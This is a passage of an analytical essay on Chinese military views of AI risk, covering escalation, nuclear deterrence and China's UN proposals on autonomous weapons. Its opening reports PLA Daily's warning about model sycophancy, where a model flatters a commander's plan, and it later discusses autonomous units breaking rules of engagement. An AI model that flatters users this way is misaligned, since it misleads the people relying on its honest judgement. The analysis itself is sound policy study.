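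PLA Daily has also warned about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. People rate a model's answers during training and often prefer those that agree with them, so the model learns to agree. If a commander asks whether his plan to attack from the north is sound, the model may list the plan's strengths and say little about the alternatives, leaving him more confident without having learned anything. According to Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, the newspaper wrote in June 2026 that sycophancy is far more dangerous in the military than in daily life and would make miscalculation more likely.

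A PLA Daily article of 5 November 2026 argues that AI has embedded uncertainty less visibly in every link of the chain of command, rather than removing it. In a December 2026 commentary in the same newspaper, *在拥抱智能中有效驾驭智能*, Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan warn that faked and contaminated data can mislead a commander who thinks he sees the whole battlefield. They also fear that autonomous units, pursuing maximum destruction, could break the rules of engagement or cross political red lines.

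Sun and Li want the commander to be the last "gate" before action, taking back the decision at once if the system's instructions conflict with the design of the operation. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) reports that the newspaper took a similar line in January 2025, preferring that people plan and AI execute. But a commander is a weak safeguard if the software keeps reinforcing his views or if he has no time to check its work. Sun and Li recognise part of this problem when they say that some commanders gradually come to depend on the software's answers.

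In the spring of 2026, an American error gave Chinese analysts a real example of unreliable military AI. US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN reported that an analyst had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts, and then used AI to write the report. The chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Aircraft were already in the air when a slower, closer review found the mistake and stopped the operation, which also shows the value of checking. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports that Shen Yi of Fudan University blamed the priority of speed over verification. Feng's newspaper, the state-run Global Times, has an interest in presenting American AI as reckless, but the facts of the case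 came from CNN.

### Would these doubts slow a race?

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates when doubts about reliability could prevent a race to the bottom. Two rival militaries each choose whether to test a new system fully or rush it into service. If both test, each gets a benefit of 3. If both rush, each gets 1. If only one rushes, it gets 4 for being first and the other gets 0.

| One side's choice | Its result if the rival tests | Its result if the rival rushes |
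|---|---|---|
| Test fully | 3 | 0 |
| Rush, if failures cost it nothing | 4 | 1 |
| Rush, if failures cost it 2 | 2 | −1 |

When failures carry no penalty, each side does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival tests, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival rushes. The result is a race to the bottom in which both sides rush and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had tested.

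Suppose a rushed system fails often enough to reduce its owner's payoff by 2. It might shoot down friendly aircraft, for example, or break down in the first week of a war. Testing then becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, because 3 is more than 2 and 0 is more than −1. With these numbers, any reduction greater than 1 is enough. Both sides then have a reason to test, even without a treaty or trust in each other.

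The side that rushes has to suffer the consequences. If a faulty drone sinks a neutral tanker and the drone's owner suffers none, the owner has no more reason to test than before. Decision-makers also have to expect the consequences. If only one side expects them, that side will test while the other rushes, and it will get 0 instead of 3. It would therefore benefit from convincing its rival that hurried systems fail.

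Many of the writers Bresnick studied have reason to favour testing, because they expect untrustworthy AI to hit friendly forces and soldiers to misuse it or refuse to use it. But they don't decide what the PLA buys or when it goes into service, and other military authors are more confident. In August 2026, the Ukrainian website InternetUA reported on an article by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University (Sizov, 2026). Zhu wants the PLA to gather huge amounts of combat data, let algorithms produce the best plans and use AI to automate decisions in real time.

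Purchasing records also suggest that the PLA is in a hurry. Probasco and colleagues found that it favours prototypes and short acquisition timelines. This doesn't necessarily mean that it skips tests, since building a prototype is a common way to find faults early. Sending prototypes to combat units before correcting the faults would be more worrying, but requests for proposals can't show whether the PLA does this.

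Xi's distrust of his officers could also lead China to rush military AI into use. Lim describes an argument by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul that China's leaders may turn to AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. A leader who thinks this way may tolerate the software's failures because he already considers his commanders flawed. PLA Daily gives this idea almost no support and insists that commanders keep the final decision. But the leadership, which controls the newspaper, has removed many of the experienced commanders who would have to catch the software's mistakes.

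## How could military AI turn a crisis into a war?

Unreliable software is especially dangerous during a crisis, when two armed forces face each other and neither government has yet decided to fight. A crisis escalates when it becomes more violent or spreads, for example when a collision between patrol ships leads to shots and then to an attack on a port. Many Chinese specialists believe AI would make escalation harder to stop.

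*Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare. Almost every article that discusses escalation argues that AI will make it harder to control. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology expect large-scale military use of AI to make crises more uncertain and less controllable, which could lead to war. Air force scholars also write that AI systems will "aggravate the uncontrollable degree" of crises.

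This agreement may partly reflect how Bresnick chose the articles, which probably overlap with the 59 articles on obstacles in his longer study. Such a sample would be less likely to include an author who thinks AI would calm a crisis, perhaps by showing commanders more clearly what the other side is doing.

### How a clash could get out of hand

Some Chinese analysts, like Scharre, worry that AI will make combat too fast for people to direct. In 2019, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association described an extreme version, which it called "flash wars". It expected that once armies use drone swarms and hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, autonomous combat between machines might be "the only way out". If each side's software answers the other's moves within ten seconds, and an officer needs three minutes to find out what has happened, the two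 systems can make 18 moves before the officer knows about the first.

To keep up, a military may let machines decide when to act. Some writers Bresnick cites fear that autonomous systems could push both sides toward "infinite escalation". Delegating these decisions can be dangerous even when events move slowly. A ship's captain may ignore a provocation because he knows that his president is about to meet the other side's leader, but an autonomous gun programmed to return fire will do so unless its designers thought of that situation.

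AI behaviour that nobody can explain could also escalate a crisis. If a drone suddenly turns towards a foreign warship, its owner may want to say that this was an accident, but can't offer much evidence if the engineers can't tell why the drone turned. The other side then has to choose between accepting the excuse and preparing for an attack.

Some experts also expect the race itself to cause accidents, because countries may deploy systems before testing them properly. A malfunction could then lead to "uncontrolled conflict escalation". Even a country that tests its own weapons carefully could be drawn into a war by a rival's faulty drone, so each side has a selfish reason to care how well the other tests.

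The same experts fear that AI will escalate conflicts in cyberspace. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association thought people would have to rely on intelligent systems to fight for them there. An intruder in a military network may be spying or preparing to disable it, and the early steps can look the same. A program that has to respond at once may treat spying as an attack. If it strikes back at the computer the intrusion seems to come from, it may also hit a third country whose computer the intruder was using.

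All of these are forecasts. Nobody has documented AI starting a war between states. The closest recent case, an American plan to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, ended when a slower review found the error.

### Crises that Beijing expected to control

These worries contradict an older body of Chinese military thought. PLA theorists write about "war situation control", the idea that commanders can control a conflict so that it serves political aims without growing into an unwanted war. Bresnick says that in Chinese theory, a crisis offers opportunities to seize, and political goals matter more than avoiding clashes. According to official PLA guidance from 2013, measured escalation could help achieve those goals. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* also emphasizes controlling escalation.

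Bresnick found that Chinese views on controlling war had become more cautious in recent years, and that theorists had always been less sure they could contain a nuclear conflict. But they still seemed optimistic that good planning and technology would let Beijing control a local war fought with networked forces.

Bresnick sees the same confidence in China's behaviour. Chinese forces have made risky manoeuvres close to American ships and aircraft, which senior US officials interpret as an attempt to force the US to change its lawful operations. Beijing cut off military communication channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. It also did not answer calls from the US defence secretary during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. The two militaries reopened their channels late that year. A government might behave like this because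 it believes it can stop a crisis whenever it chooses, but it might also want to show anger.

The two schools disagree about how technology affects a commander's control of the fighting. The older school thinks better sensors and networks increase his control by giving him more information. The newer school thinks AI will also leave him less time, and that some of what it tells him will be wrong. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on the system. Software that sorts radar tracks gives an officer information without forcing him to act, whereas an autonomous swarm may act before he understands the situation.

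If the newer view prevailed in Beijing, risky manoeuvres would become less attractive, because China could no longer count on stopping an escalation when it chose. Leaders would have more reason to answer calls from other governments during a crisis. They might also keep autonomous weapons away from foreign ships in peacetime.

However, a government can also use the fear of losing control to put pressure on an opponent. In 1960 the American strategist Thomas Schelling described "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a state deliberately raises a risk that neither side fully controls so that its opponent will back down. A Chinese strategist could accept all the claims about AI in the newer work and conclude that Washington will now back down sooner, and an American strategist could reason the same way about Beijing.

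In September 2024, Bresnick saw no sign that China would soon change its approach to crises or its official guidance on them. Chinese officials have since continued to call for human control of weapons. In March 2026 a Defence Ministry spokesman said that people must control all relevant weapon systems to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). But he was answering a question about American demands on technology companies, and his statement concerned how a military should use weapons, not whether China should try to gain from a crisis, so it doesn't show that the PLA has abandoned the older doctrine.

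### Would a person overrule the machine?

In a 2025 article in the Shanghai journal *Global Review* (国际展望), Ding Yi of Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and co-author Jiang doubt that keeping a person in charge, the usual answer to these dangers, would be enough. They point out that the United States officially promises to keep a "human in the loop" in nuclear decisions, meaning that a person must confirm any order to use the weapons. They argue that this person will inevitably depend on the AI's judgement.

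Part of their argument is that AI leaves commanders less time to think. They describe a Carnegie Mellon University team, supported by the US military, that used satellites, existing networks and AI to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Once forces operate at that pace, a commander who takes 20 minutes to decide may lose. A nuclear crisis adds extreme stress and more information than anyone can absorb. Software can process this information quickly and is not affected by stress, so a frightened commander has good reason to want its advice.

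They also think people trust machines too much. People resent a person's betrayal more than a machine's failure, and they don't have to worry that a machine will remember how they treated it. Operators may also assume that a new system has the same safeguards as the one it replaced. For example, an officer may skip phoning a radar station because he believes the new software has already compared the two radars, even though its designers left that step out.

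Ding and Jiang give a real example from Gaza, where the Israeli military used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected targets for bombing. Operators said they did little more than approve its choices, and basically treated them as if a human had made them.

Deferring to a machine would be harmless if the machine were always right. Ding and Jiang give several reasons why it might be wrong in a nuclear crisis:

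- Engineers have very little data on which to train such a system, so it may misread a tense situation.
- Some bases and command systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Software may fail to tell whether an attack on one of them is part of a conventional campaign or an attempt to destroy nuclear weapons.
- An enemy, or someone else who wants a war, could feed the system false radar signals or corrupt its sensor data.
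- Developers may build their own assumptions into it. If they expect hostility between China and the United States, its recommendations may be more aggressive.

The ambiguity about bases matters especially to China, which fears for its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Suppose American missiles hit a base where the PLA keeps conventional launchers beside nuclear ones. The Americans may have wanted only to protect Taiwan from the conventional missiles. A program that counts destroyed launchers would correctly report a loss of nuclear forces, but the Chinese leadership would also need to know what the Americans intended and whether they planned to continue.

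Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a program examines 1,000 harmless events each year, such as satellite launches and strange radar echoes, and mistakes one of them for an attack. Suppose also that a real attack comes once in 50 years and the program always detects it. Over 50 years it will produce 50 false alarms and one real one. The program is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but only about 2 per cent of its alarms are real, so an officer who believes an alarm will probably be wrong. In a crisis, a real attack is more likely and an alarm deserves more weight, but nobody knows how much more.

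Ding and Jiang's claim about human deference is stronger than their evidence for it. Their research on trust concerns technology in general, and their military examples are American and Israeli. The Carnegie Mellon result shows that a decision can be faster, but not that the person making it stopped thinking. In Gaza, people other than the operators suffered most from the system's mistakes. A leader who ordered a nuclear attack because of a false alarm could expect the destruction of his own cities, so he has a much stronger motive to check than those operators had.

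People can also trust machines too little. In an interview on the podcast Horns of a Dilemma (2026), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz discussed both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject software's advice even when it is good. An officer who has seen a program mistake a flock of birds for a missile may ignore its next warning, even if it is correct. It is therefore safer to conclude that commanders will sometimes wrongly defer to software than that they inevitably will. Horowitz also noted that nuclear applications rely on simulated data, which supports Ding and Jiang's point about training.

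Ding and Jiang direct this argument at the United States, but it also applies to China. They recommend that China use AI to improve its own early warning and command systems, because this would make errors less likely and give leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and software can identify it in one minute, where analysts need 11, leaders have 29 minutes to decide instead of 19.

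Those ten minutes help only if people use them to check the warning. If commanders defer to software as readily as Ding and Jiang expect, they will believe the alarm after one minute and have more time to prepare a mistaken retaliation. Ding and Jiang partly address this by calling for operating rules based on organisations that handle dangerous technology well. Such organisations train staff thoroughly, pay attention to small accidents and practise for emergencies. But Ding and Jiang give no reason to think a Chinese officer would resist the pressures they expect to overwhelm an American one.

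China is already building systems in which AI suggests targets and people make the choice. Semafor's *China’s military unveils AI system for coordinating air strikes* (2026) describes an "intelligent strike planning system" that helps commanders and pilots prioritise targets and allocate resources. Whether people really choose the targets depends on how much time they have and how often they reject the system's suggestions.

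Qi has a broader objection to relying on a person at the end of the process. He expects AI to be present at many points in a military organisation, so controlling it will involve much more than keeping it out of nuclear launch decisions. One program might select the satellite images an analyst sees, another might rank the threats the analyst reports, and a third might draft options for a leader. The leader could reject every option and still never learn about an image the first program left out. Qi also fears that a fast, AI-driven battlefield could "seduce" commanders into turning an isolated incident into a major confrontation.

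In March 2026 Jiang extended his doubts to large language models, telling China Daily that they were not predictable, stable or safe enough for direct use in lethal autonomous weapons, and that errors on a real battlefield could make international conflict more likely (Yang, 2026, *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*). He was commenting on a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so this too was a judgement about American policy.

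### A drone near a warship

Chinese officials were expressing similar fears in private in 2018. Gregory Allen, an American analyst, made four trips to China in the second half of that year and met diplomats, military researchers and company executives. He described the meetings in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Officials told him that AI would make misperception and unintended escalation more likely because countries had no clear norms for using it. One said that AI "will lower the threshold of military action", since a state that risks no casualties may be more willing to attack.

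Allen gave a journalist a more specific example. An anonymous Chinese official had described to him "unintentional escalation related to the use of a drone" (Vincent, 2019, *China is worried an AI arms race could lead to accidental war*). This is thin evidence of what Beijing thought, because it comes from one official through one foreign analyst, and it is also old. But a retired Chinese major general made a related point openly at the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, saying that replacing soldiers with robots would prevent casualties but also make war easier (Huang, *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable*).

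China was meanwhile selling such machines. Allen told Vincent that China was "more aggressive" than the United States about bringing autonomy closer to the use of lethal force. His example was the Blowfish A2, an armed drone whose maker advertised it as able to strike autonomously. He did not think this made the officials insincere, since countries often complain about an arms race while taking part in it.

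A drone can also make restraint easier. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought killing people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have decided differently if a pilot had died. So drones probably make small clashes more common but each one less likely to lead to war. AI could remove some of this advantage if a machine responds before a president can decide that the loss doesn't justify retaliation.

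An imaginary encounter shows how these dangers could combine. During a dispute over a reef in the South China Sea, a Chinese drone follows an American destroyer. The PLA has put the drone into service early, without testing its software against strong jamming. The destroyer jams the drone's radio link, so the drone loses contact with its operators and begins to fly itself. It turns towards the ship to find a better signal.

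The destroyer's software compares the drone's turn with past attacks by explosive drones and reports a 90 per cent chance that this is another attack. The drone is 40 seconds away. The officer on duty could wait to see whether it turns back, but the software has been right in every exercise he remembers, so he orders the crew to shoot it down.

Nobody has died, and the crisis could end here. But a second Chinese drone records the American missile after arriving too late to record the turn that provoked it. A command program in China reports an unprovoked attack and recommends that nearby ships switch on their targeting radars. At the same moment, American software detects an intruder in the destroyer's satellite network. The intruder has been spying there for weeks, but the software classifies the intrusion as part of the same operation. The American commander now believes he faces a drone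 attack, a cyberattack and preparations for a missile strike, while his Chinese counterpart believes the Americans fired first without cause.

People could stop this sequence at several points. Better testing might have kept the drone on course, and a second officer might have questioned the 90 per cent figure. After the shot, the two commanders would need to exchange facts quickly. Qi proposes a communication channel only for this purpose, which the two sides would use to establish whether a dangerous anomaly in an AI system is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", leaving blame for later. In this case, the Chinese side could report when the drone lost its link, say that the fault affected no other aircraft, and confirm that it had recalled the second drone.

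The Americans would have to decide whether to believe this while Chinese radars were still tracking their ship. The Chinese operators would need to find out what had gone wrong with a drone now at the bottom of the sea. If Beijing still thought it could control the crisis and gain from it, it might not answer the call.

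## Why do Chinese researchers fear for the country's nuclear deterrent?

Many Chinese researchers believe AI makes China more likely to lose its nuclear weapons, because it could help the United States find missiles that China protects by hiding them. A clash at sea would become far more dangerous if China's leaders thought they were about to lose those weapons.

### Why survival matters so much to China

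China promises never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, a policy known as no first use. It repeated the promise in two white papers in 2025 and said it would never use or threaten to use them against countries that have none. China also says it keeps its nuclear forces at the "minimum level required for national security", according to *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026).

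A country with this policy can't save its missiles by firing them first, so it has to convince its enemies that enough of the missiles would survive a surprise attack to do terrible damage in return. Strategists call this ability to strike back a second-strike capability.

China has fewer nuclear weapons to lose than its main rival, the United States. It has about 620 warheads, while the United States has around 1,800 deployed, according to figures in Stanciuc (2026), *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. To protect its missiles, China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, put other missiles on trucks that can move and hide, and put some on submarines. Forecasters widely expect it to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030.

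In 2018 Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University argued that AI could weaken China's nuclear deterrent without destroying its second-strike capability, by making retaliation less credible. If Beijing came to doubt that its missiles would survive, or thought Washington doubted it, both governments might behave more dangerously in a crisis, even if the missiles were still well hidden.

### From American AI to more Chinese missiles

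In their 2025 article, Ding and Jiang explain how this fear could lead to an arms race, starting with the search for Chinese missiles. Satellites, drones and intercepted signals produce more data than analysts can examine, but AI can sort through it, recognise launchers and learn where they usually go. Ding and Jiang describe American stealth drones that secretly drop sensors, and software that turns the readings into a constantly updated picture of missile sites and patrol patterns. They also cite American experiments in predicting the movements of missiles and submarines that may carry nuclear warheads.

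Some of the researchers' evidence is weak. Their source for the drones is a 2015 article by two American scholars, which predates most of today's AI. They also cite a University of Missouri team that trained software to find suspected Chinese air defence sites in satellite images. Those sites don't move, so finding them is weak evidence that AI could find mobile missile launchers.

Once American forces have found a launcher, they need a weapon that can reach it in time. Ding and Jiang expect AI to improve the guidance, range and speed of these weapons. They mention the B-21 bomber, which can carry nuclear weapons and is planned in crewed and uncrewed versions, and a drone tanker that lets fighters fly further. They also list a new component that makes American warheads more destructive by detonating them at a more precise moment. That component relies on sensors rather than on advances in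 AI, so it would threaten Chinese missiles even if AI stopped improving.

Any Chinese missiles that survived would then have to get past American missile defences. The US Missile Defense Agency is applying machine learning to detect and track incoming missiles and tell real targets from false ones. Ding and Jiang also point to Pathfinder, an American system that uses AI to analyse data from the radars guarding North America's northern approaches. So far it has shown that it can track small drones, which is much easier than stopping a nuclear warhead.

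Ding and Jiang conclude that the United States would have a stronger motive to strike first, because it could destroy more Chinese missiles on the ground and intercept more of the rest. They think this threat forces China to respond, and say it is making its missiles more mobile, easier to hide and harder to intercept. One example is the DF-41, a mobile intercontinental missile that can send several warheads to different targets.

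The DF-17 missile releases a hypersonic glider. Chinese state media call it a conventional missile, but Saalman notes that its glider can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead. An attack on DF-17s could therefore be as ambiguous as one on a base that holds both kinds of weapon.

China is also developing weapons to disrupt the American systems that would find and attack its missiles. Ding and Jiang mention electronic warfare, drones, anti-submarine forces and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They expect the security dilemma to deepen, partly because outsiders can't easily see what military software does and may exaggerate the threat.

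Their article focuses on America's temptation to strike first, but the weaker side could also be tempted. Chen and Zhu warned that leaders who feared losing their ability to retaliate would be under more pressure to attack early. China's no-first-use policy rules out a nuclear first strike, but an American president might not trust that promise during a war. The American advantage that worries Beijing could therefore make a nuclear attack on the United States more likely.

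### What a better search would cost China

If AI makes China's mobile launchers easier to find and destroy, China could need many more of them to keep the same number after an attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China has 100 launchers and the United States has a 50 per cent chance of destroying each one in a surprise attack. On average, 50 survive. If AI raises that chance to 90 per cent, only 10 survive, and China would need 500 launchers to have 50 survivors again.

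| Chance of losing each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Launchers needed for 50 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 100 |
| 80% | 20 | 250 |
| 90% | 10 | 500 |
| 95% | 5 | 1,000 |

The higher the chance of losing a launcher already is, the more launchers China needs to offset a further increase. A rise from 50 to 80 per cent requires 150 more launchers, while a rise from 90 to 95 per cent requires 500 more. A modest improvement in American software could therefore lead to a very large Chinese build-up.

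Missile defence adds to the problem, because a system too small to matter against China's full force could stop much of what is left after a successful first strike. Suppose the United States can intercept 10 missiles. If 50 survive the first strike, 40 still get through, but if only 10 survive, the defence might stop them all.

The calculation leaves out several things that would help China. China could use decoys and better hiding places instead of building more launchers. If these brought the chance of losing each launcher back down from 90 to 50 per cent, the original 100 would be enough. China also has silos and submarines, which an attacker would have to deal with separately, and a single submarine that escaped could destroy several cities.

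The number of survivors could also be far from the average. If each of 100 launchers had an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving, the chance of losing them all would be only about one in 38,000. But the same software would be searching for all of them, so they might survive or perish together. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the software finds every launcher and a 10 per cent chance that a Chinese trick defeats it completely. The average is still 10 survivors, but either none or all 100 would survive. That would worry a Chinese planner, who could be left with no launchers, as well as an American president, who could face all 100.

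The calculation also doesn't show how many surviving missiles are enough to deter an attack. Ten nuclear missiles could kill millions of people, so a president might be almost as afraid of 10 as of 50. In that case, China would not need 500 launchers, even if its generals asked for them.

### The fear in recent military research

Chinese military researchers fear that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster, according to Stanciuc's account in The Next Web of a New York Times report by Chris Buckley. Buckley reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies for the report, which was published on 23 November 2026. Two authors from the Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States could shorten its nuclear decision-making from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less".

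Such speed would matter most against a target that moves. Suppose a launcher parks for 20 minutes and an American missile takes 15 minutes to reach it. If the Americans need 15 minutes to decide, the missile arrives after the launcher has gone, but if they decide in 90 seconds, it arrives while the launcher is still there. Faster decisions don't shorten the flight, though, so a launcher that never parked for more than 10 minutes would still escape unless the missile could be redirected in flight.

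The 90-second figure is an estimate by people outside the American system of what the United States could do, and it may be another overestimate of the kind CSET found. It could still influence Chinese planning if officers believe it.

Experts who spoke to the newspaper suggested the worry extends beyond military journals. Gerald C. Brown, a former State Department analyst, said Beijing believes AI will make it much harder for China's missiles to survive. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS wrote that the risks are a serious concern in Beijing. Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security, said the American lead in advanced chips adds to the concern.

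China is also working on AI for its own missiles, including tests of AI to help them evade defences. *China Seeks More "Penetrating" Hypersonic Missiles With AI-Enabled "Intercept Avoid"*, an article on the military news website Warrior Maven, describes a proposal from the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Engineers now program much of a hypersonic glider's route before launch. The Nanjing researchers want an onboard neural network to estimate an interceptor's path and steer the glider away from it. This is research, and it doesn't show that China has put such a network in a working missile.

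The Chinese air force's Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on the opposite problem, using AI to predict a hypersonic glider's course. Saalman also thinks AI pattern recognition could help the nuclear-capable DF-26 missile hit moving ships. But public sources often don't show what AI does in a Chinese weapon, and she found no discussion of AI in connection with China's main submarine-launched missiles.

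A missile that can dodge interceptors would help China retaliate with the few missiles that survived an attack. American planners would notice that China could also use it to attack first.

### How far Chinese experts disagree

Chinese scholars disagree about how much danger AI poses to nuclear forces. Su and Yuan (2023) collected and translated passages from both sides in an annotated bibliography, *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*.

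Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University, one of the more worried researchers, wrote in 2022 that machine learning could greatly improve a country's ability to disarm a nuclear opponent with conventional weapons. One side could then destroy the other without being destroyed itself. A conventional attack on China's nuclear forces would put the country in a particularly difficult position, because a strict reading of its no-first-use policy would forbid a nuclear reply. Zhang added that some states might want the ability to strike first merely to gain bargaining power.

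Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing made a similar argument in 2021. They feared that a state with AI that finds hidden launchers could hope to eliminate an opponent's nuclear forces in a single strike. They also warned that people would struggle to stop a false alarm from an automated early-warning system.

Jia Zifang and Wang Dong, who expected AI to produce only a better form of informatized war, were much less worried. They accepted that AI could in theory help a major power search for another's nuclear weapons, but thought this would be difficult in practice. They also thought that even a better search would not fundamentally change the weapons' chances of survival, and that AI would do little to stop missiles in flight.

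Cai Cuihong and Dai Liting reached the same conclusion in 2022. They argued that the data for locating nuclear weapons is limited and hard to analyse. They expected that, for the foreseeable future, enough weapons would survive a nuclear or conventional attack that no major country would have a motive to strike first.

AI has become much better at analysing images since these four scholars wrote, which weakens part of their case. But software can't recognise a launcher that no sensor has detected, and it can still confuse launchers with other vehicles. Suppose it finds 90 of 100 launchers but also mistakes 300 trucks for launchers. The attacker then has to hit 390 targets, and 10 launchers still escape.

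Despite their fears, Chen and Zhu thought China could at least partly solve the problem by strengthening silos, attacking the enemy's sensors and using AI-generated data to deceive its software. They also thought better reconnaissance could give leaders more reliable information about what the other side was doing. Zhang similarly thought AI could make early warning more reliable and help enforce arms control agreements.

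Whether such measures would be enough depends on how much doubt it takes to deter an attack. If a president would strike only when almost certain of destroying every missile, China needs to keep just a few hidden. But if Chen and Zhu are right about credibility, deterrence could weaken well before a president could be that certain.

Chinese authors also disagree about using AI in nuclear command. Wu Xiaolong and two co-authors wrote in 2020 that AI could analyse intelligence, improve command systems and make launchers more autonomous. They thought autonomous launchers were technically possible, but saw obstacles in reliability, law, public opinion and the military's lack of trust in such systems. Han Hongtao suggested in 2022 that AI could protect command networks from cyberattacks and let them repair themselves. This would also help China retaliate after an attack, because its surviving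 missiles can only be used if they receive the order to fire.

Long Kun and Xu Nengwu took the opposite view in the same year. They wanted nuclear powers to ban AI from nuclear command and control and to agree not to carry nuclear weapons on unmanned platforms. Su and Yuan nevertheless found a general consensus that AI should only assist at the strategic level and that people should make the final decision. The Chinese and American leaders endorsed this principle for nuclear weapons in 2024.

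These authors write mostly about other countries' systems, so they reveal little about how China uses AI in its own nuclear command. They also rely heavily on Western research, so when a Chinese and an American scholar agree that AI threatens mobile missiles, the Chinese scholar may have taken the idea from American work, as Ding and Jiang did with the sensor-dropping drones.

### Would China be building up anyway?

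Ding and Jiang overstate how much of China's nuclear build-up is a response to American AI. In its 2015 defence white paper, a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Se-dol, China already stressed early warning, command and control, rapid response and the ability to penetrate missile defences. It listed the same priorities in November 2025. State television was reporting successful tests of the DF-41 missile by 2017, and the DF-17 appeared in a parade in 2019. Missiles take years to develop, so work on both probably began before AI became a major concern.

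China had other reasons to worry. Ding and Jiang's survey of earlier research cites scholars who thought American missile defence and other new weapons could weaken China's ability to retaliate. Ambition probably matters too. Su and Yuan describe a world-class military as a key part of China's pursuit of great-power status by mid-century.

Fear that AI will find hidden launchers explains China's silos especially poorly. Silos can't move and foreigners have already counted them, so better search methods would put them in little more danger. They might still be a sensible precaution if China expects its mobile launchers to become easier to find, because an attacker would need many warheads to destroy the silos. At two warheads per silo, destroying all 320 would take 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has deployed.

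Silos would also be useful if China wanted to fire its missiles before an incoming attack could destroy them, a practice called launch on warning. The Pentagon believes China is preparing to do this. Finding the missiles would then be much less useful to an attacker, because they would be gone before the attack arrived. But Chinese leaders would have only minutes to decide whether a warning was real, and they might trust the software too readily.

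Ding and Jiang suggest that China could press all nuclear powers to give up launch on warning, since a false alarm could start a nuclear war. China would then have to depend on its missiles surviving an attack, and its researchers increasingly fear that the missiles wouldn't survive.

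## What rules has China proposed, and does its conduct match them?

Since 2016 the Chinese government has proposed limits on AI in war, mostly in short papers for the United Nations. It has asked countries to keep weapons under human control, to test their systems and to stop seeking "absolute military advantage". It has also supported a ban on some autonomous weapons. The PLA could probably obey most of these rules without giving up any weapon it is known to be building, because each country would decide for itself what the rules require, and the ban would cover weapons that hardly any army would want.

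### The papers of 2016 to 2022

China's first proposals concerned lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without human intervention. States discuss LAWS under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including one that bans lasers designed to blind people. In *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review* (2016), China supported a similar binding protocol on LAWS "to fill the legal gap".

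China's position shifted twice in April 2018. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the PLA, pointed out in Lawfare that a new Chinese paper left out the protocol and recommended only considering how general legal norms apply. A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Campaigners reported that the delegation stressed the ban would cover only use, according to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018).

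A ban only on using autonomous weapons would still let a country develop and stockpile them. Neighbours that didn't trust its promise never to use them would want similar weapons, so the ban might do little to slow a race.

The 2018 paper also explained what China means by LAWS. Such a weapon has five features:

- **Lethality:** it carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no person intervenes or controls it at any point in its task.
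- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate effects:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

In December 2021 China widened its proposals from autonomous weapons to military AI as a whole in its Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). According to a summary in the state newspaper China Daily, countries should obey international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight. They must also keep their weapon systems under human control, and major countries in particular should be prudent in developing military AI.

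The ministry also asked countries to avoid immature technology that could have serious consequences. This proposal addresses the race to the bottom more directly than any of China's others. An air force whose software confuses buses with tanks in fog would have to wait until engineers had fixed it. But the ministry didn't define maturity or say who should judge it, so an air force worried about a rival's new aircraft could declare its own software mature.

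The position paper made requests of every government, including China's, but China accepted no legal duty. The Next Web's headline, *China’s new AI policy doesn’t prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021), is therefore right. The article also dismissed the paper as "gibberish", which is unfair to the clause on immature technology, since that clause is clear enough to be useful.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divided these weapons into two classes. "Unacceptable" systems have the five features from 2018, and China suggested that states could prohibit them as they had prohibited blinding lasers. "Acceptable" systems may be highly autonomous but are always under human control. People must be able to suspend them at any time, and their use must follow humanitarian law. Each country would choose its own measures to regulate them.

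### A drone that its owner can recall

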